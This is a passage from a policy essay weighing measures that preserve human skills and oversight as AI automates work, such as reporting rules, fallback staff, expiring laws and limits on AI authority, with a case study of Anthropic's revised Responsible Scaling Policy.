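| Reporting data on AI use and jobs | Staff time | Almost none | The ability to judge and aim later measures | A permanent gap in the data |
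| Preserving skills and fallback staff | Salaries and training | Months | A return to human work | Years of retraining |
| Laws that expire | Legislators' time at each renewal | None, since they end by themselves | A new decision with better evidence | No protection until a new law passes |
| Limits on AI's authority in public bodies | Slower or dearer decisions | Days to months | People's right to make the decision | Officials may stop practising and leave |

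Reporting requirements are the cheapest measure, and a government is unlikely to regret them. Hawley and Warner's bill on reporting job losses, for example, would not stop any company from using AI, and Congress could end the reports if they proved useless. But a government that wants a baseline has to start collecting data early, because it can't find out in 2032 how many mistakes planning officers caught in 2026 if nobody recorded them at the time.

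Preserving skills costs more. If a council could manage with two planning officers but keeps four, and each extra officer costs £60,000 a year, it spends an extra £1.2 million over ten years. If the extra officers prove unnecessary, it can stop paying for them within months. The US Navy, by contrast, let a skill lapse. In the 2000s it stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was better. About ten years later, worried about attacks on the satellite system, it brought the subject back with help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. One institution keeping the skill was enough, as Croy's weaker rule implies.

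Recent policies on skills mostly have a different aim. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes more training in using AI, not in working without it. The European Union's AI Act comes closer by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months. Even once the rules apply, an organisation could meet the oversight requirement with one competent person and nobody to replace them.

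Laws that expire force legislators to reconsider them. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill applies an expiry date to a limit on regulation rather than to a regulation, ending its ban on state laws about AI development after three years. This would limit the harm if the ban proved to be a mistake, but states would still lose three years in which they might have tried their own rules.

Whether an expiring law is renewed depends on who needs it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In 2004 it let the ban lapse, so opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. British income tax also expires every year, but Parliament always renews it because the government depends on the money. A temporary tax on AI could likewise become permanent, while a temporary rule on human oversight could lapse. Expiry dates are therefore safest for measures that could lapse for a year or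 two without much harm.

Limits on AI's authority protect human influence most directly, and governments have both added and removed them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of high-impact uses of AI and to stop uses that did not meet its standards, although officials can grant waivers. The same year, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act loosened the restrictions on important decisions made without meaningful human involvement, allowing most of them if people can contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

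A right to human review is less help than it appears if a council later wants to stop using software to decide applications. If only 2 per cent of applicants ask for a review, the council needs very few officers, and they will see only disputed cases. Requiring officers to decide a random fifth of all applications costs more, but it gives them practice with ordinary cases and shows how they decide without the software.

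### When opponents can undo a measure

A measure that a government can easily correct is also easy for the measure's opponents to remove. The White House's instructions on AI replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was about a year old, and the next president could replace them just as quickly. In August 2025, before Colorado's AI law had taken effect, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026.

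Automatic triggers are not reliable either. A 1997 law required Medicare, the American health programme for older people, to cut doctors' fees whenever spending grew faster than a set target. Congress allowed a cut in 2002, but from 2003 it passed 17 measures to prevent further cuts, and it abolished the formula in 2015. Doctors were well organised and knew how much each cut would cost them. Councils and software companies might resist a planning trigger in the same way, while the residents it protects have hardly noticed a decline.

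A trigger that a company sets for itself can fail because the company can drop it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to the abilities of its AI models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of ability before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

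Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the levels had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

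Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company still says it will delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and cannot make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. That commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

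The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out its escape clause, which by the second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They also report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a level, because declaring it would have such burdensome consequences. On balance they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

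Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and told them beforehand to ignore any order to release him. Anthropic had no one under similar instructions to refuse changes to its policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

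A national law on planning offices would avoid some of these problems. Councils could not opt out of it, and none would lose money to a neighbour that ignored it. But parliament could still change or repeal it, and competition between countries would remain. If other countries ran their governments more cheaply with AI, ministers could make much the same argument as Anthropic did.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place and weakened only its policy's commitments about future ones. One case proves little, but a safeguard already in use has staff and a budget, while a promised one still has to be paid for. This is a reason to start a small version of a measure now. Ten planning offices that already decide some cases without software would be harder to close than a plan to open a hundred would be to drop.

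Officers and residents would probably defend such offices, much as pensioners defended Social Security, and might do so even if the offices proved useless. Making a measure harder for opponents to remove also makes it harder to correct, so a government has to choose according to which mistake would be worse. Keeping fallback staff for too long wastes their salaries. If the government dismisses them too soon, it may not be able to replace them for a decade, so dismissing them should require a published review and a vote. A rule about how officers use a particular program doesn't need such protection, because the program may be gone in two years and a council can restore the rule in a day.
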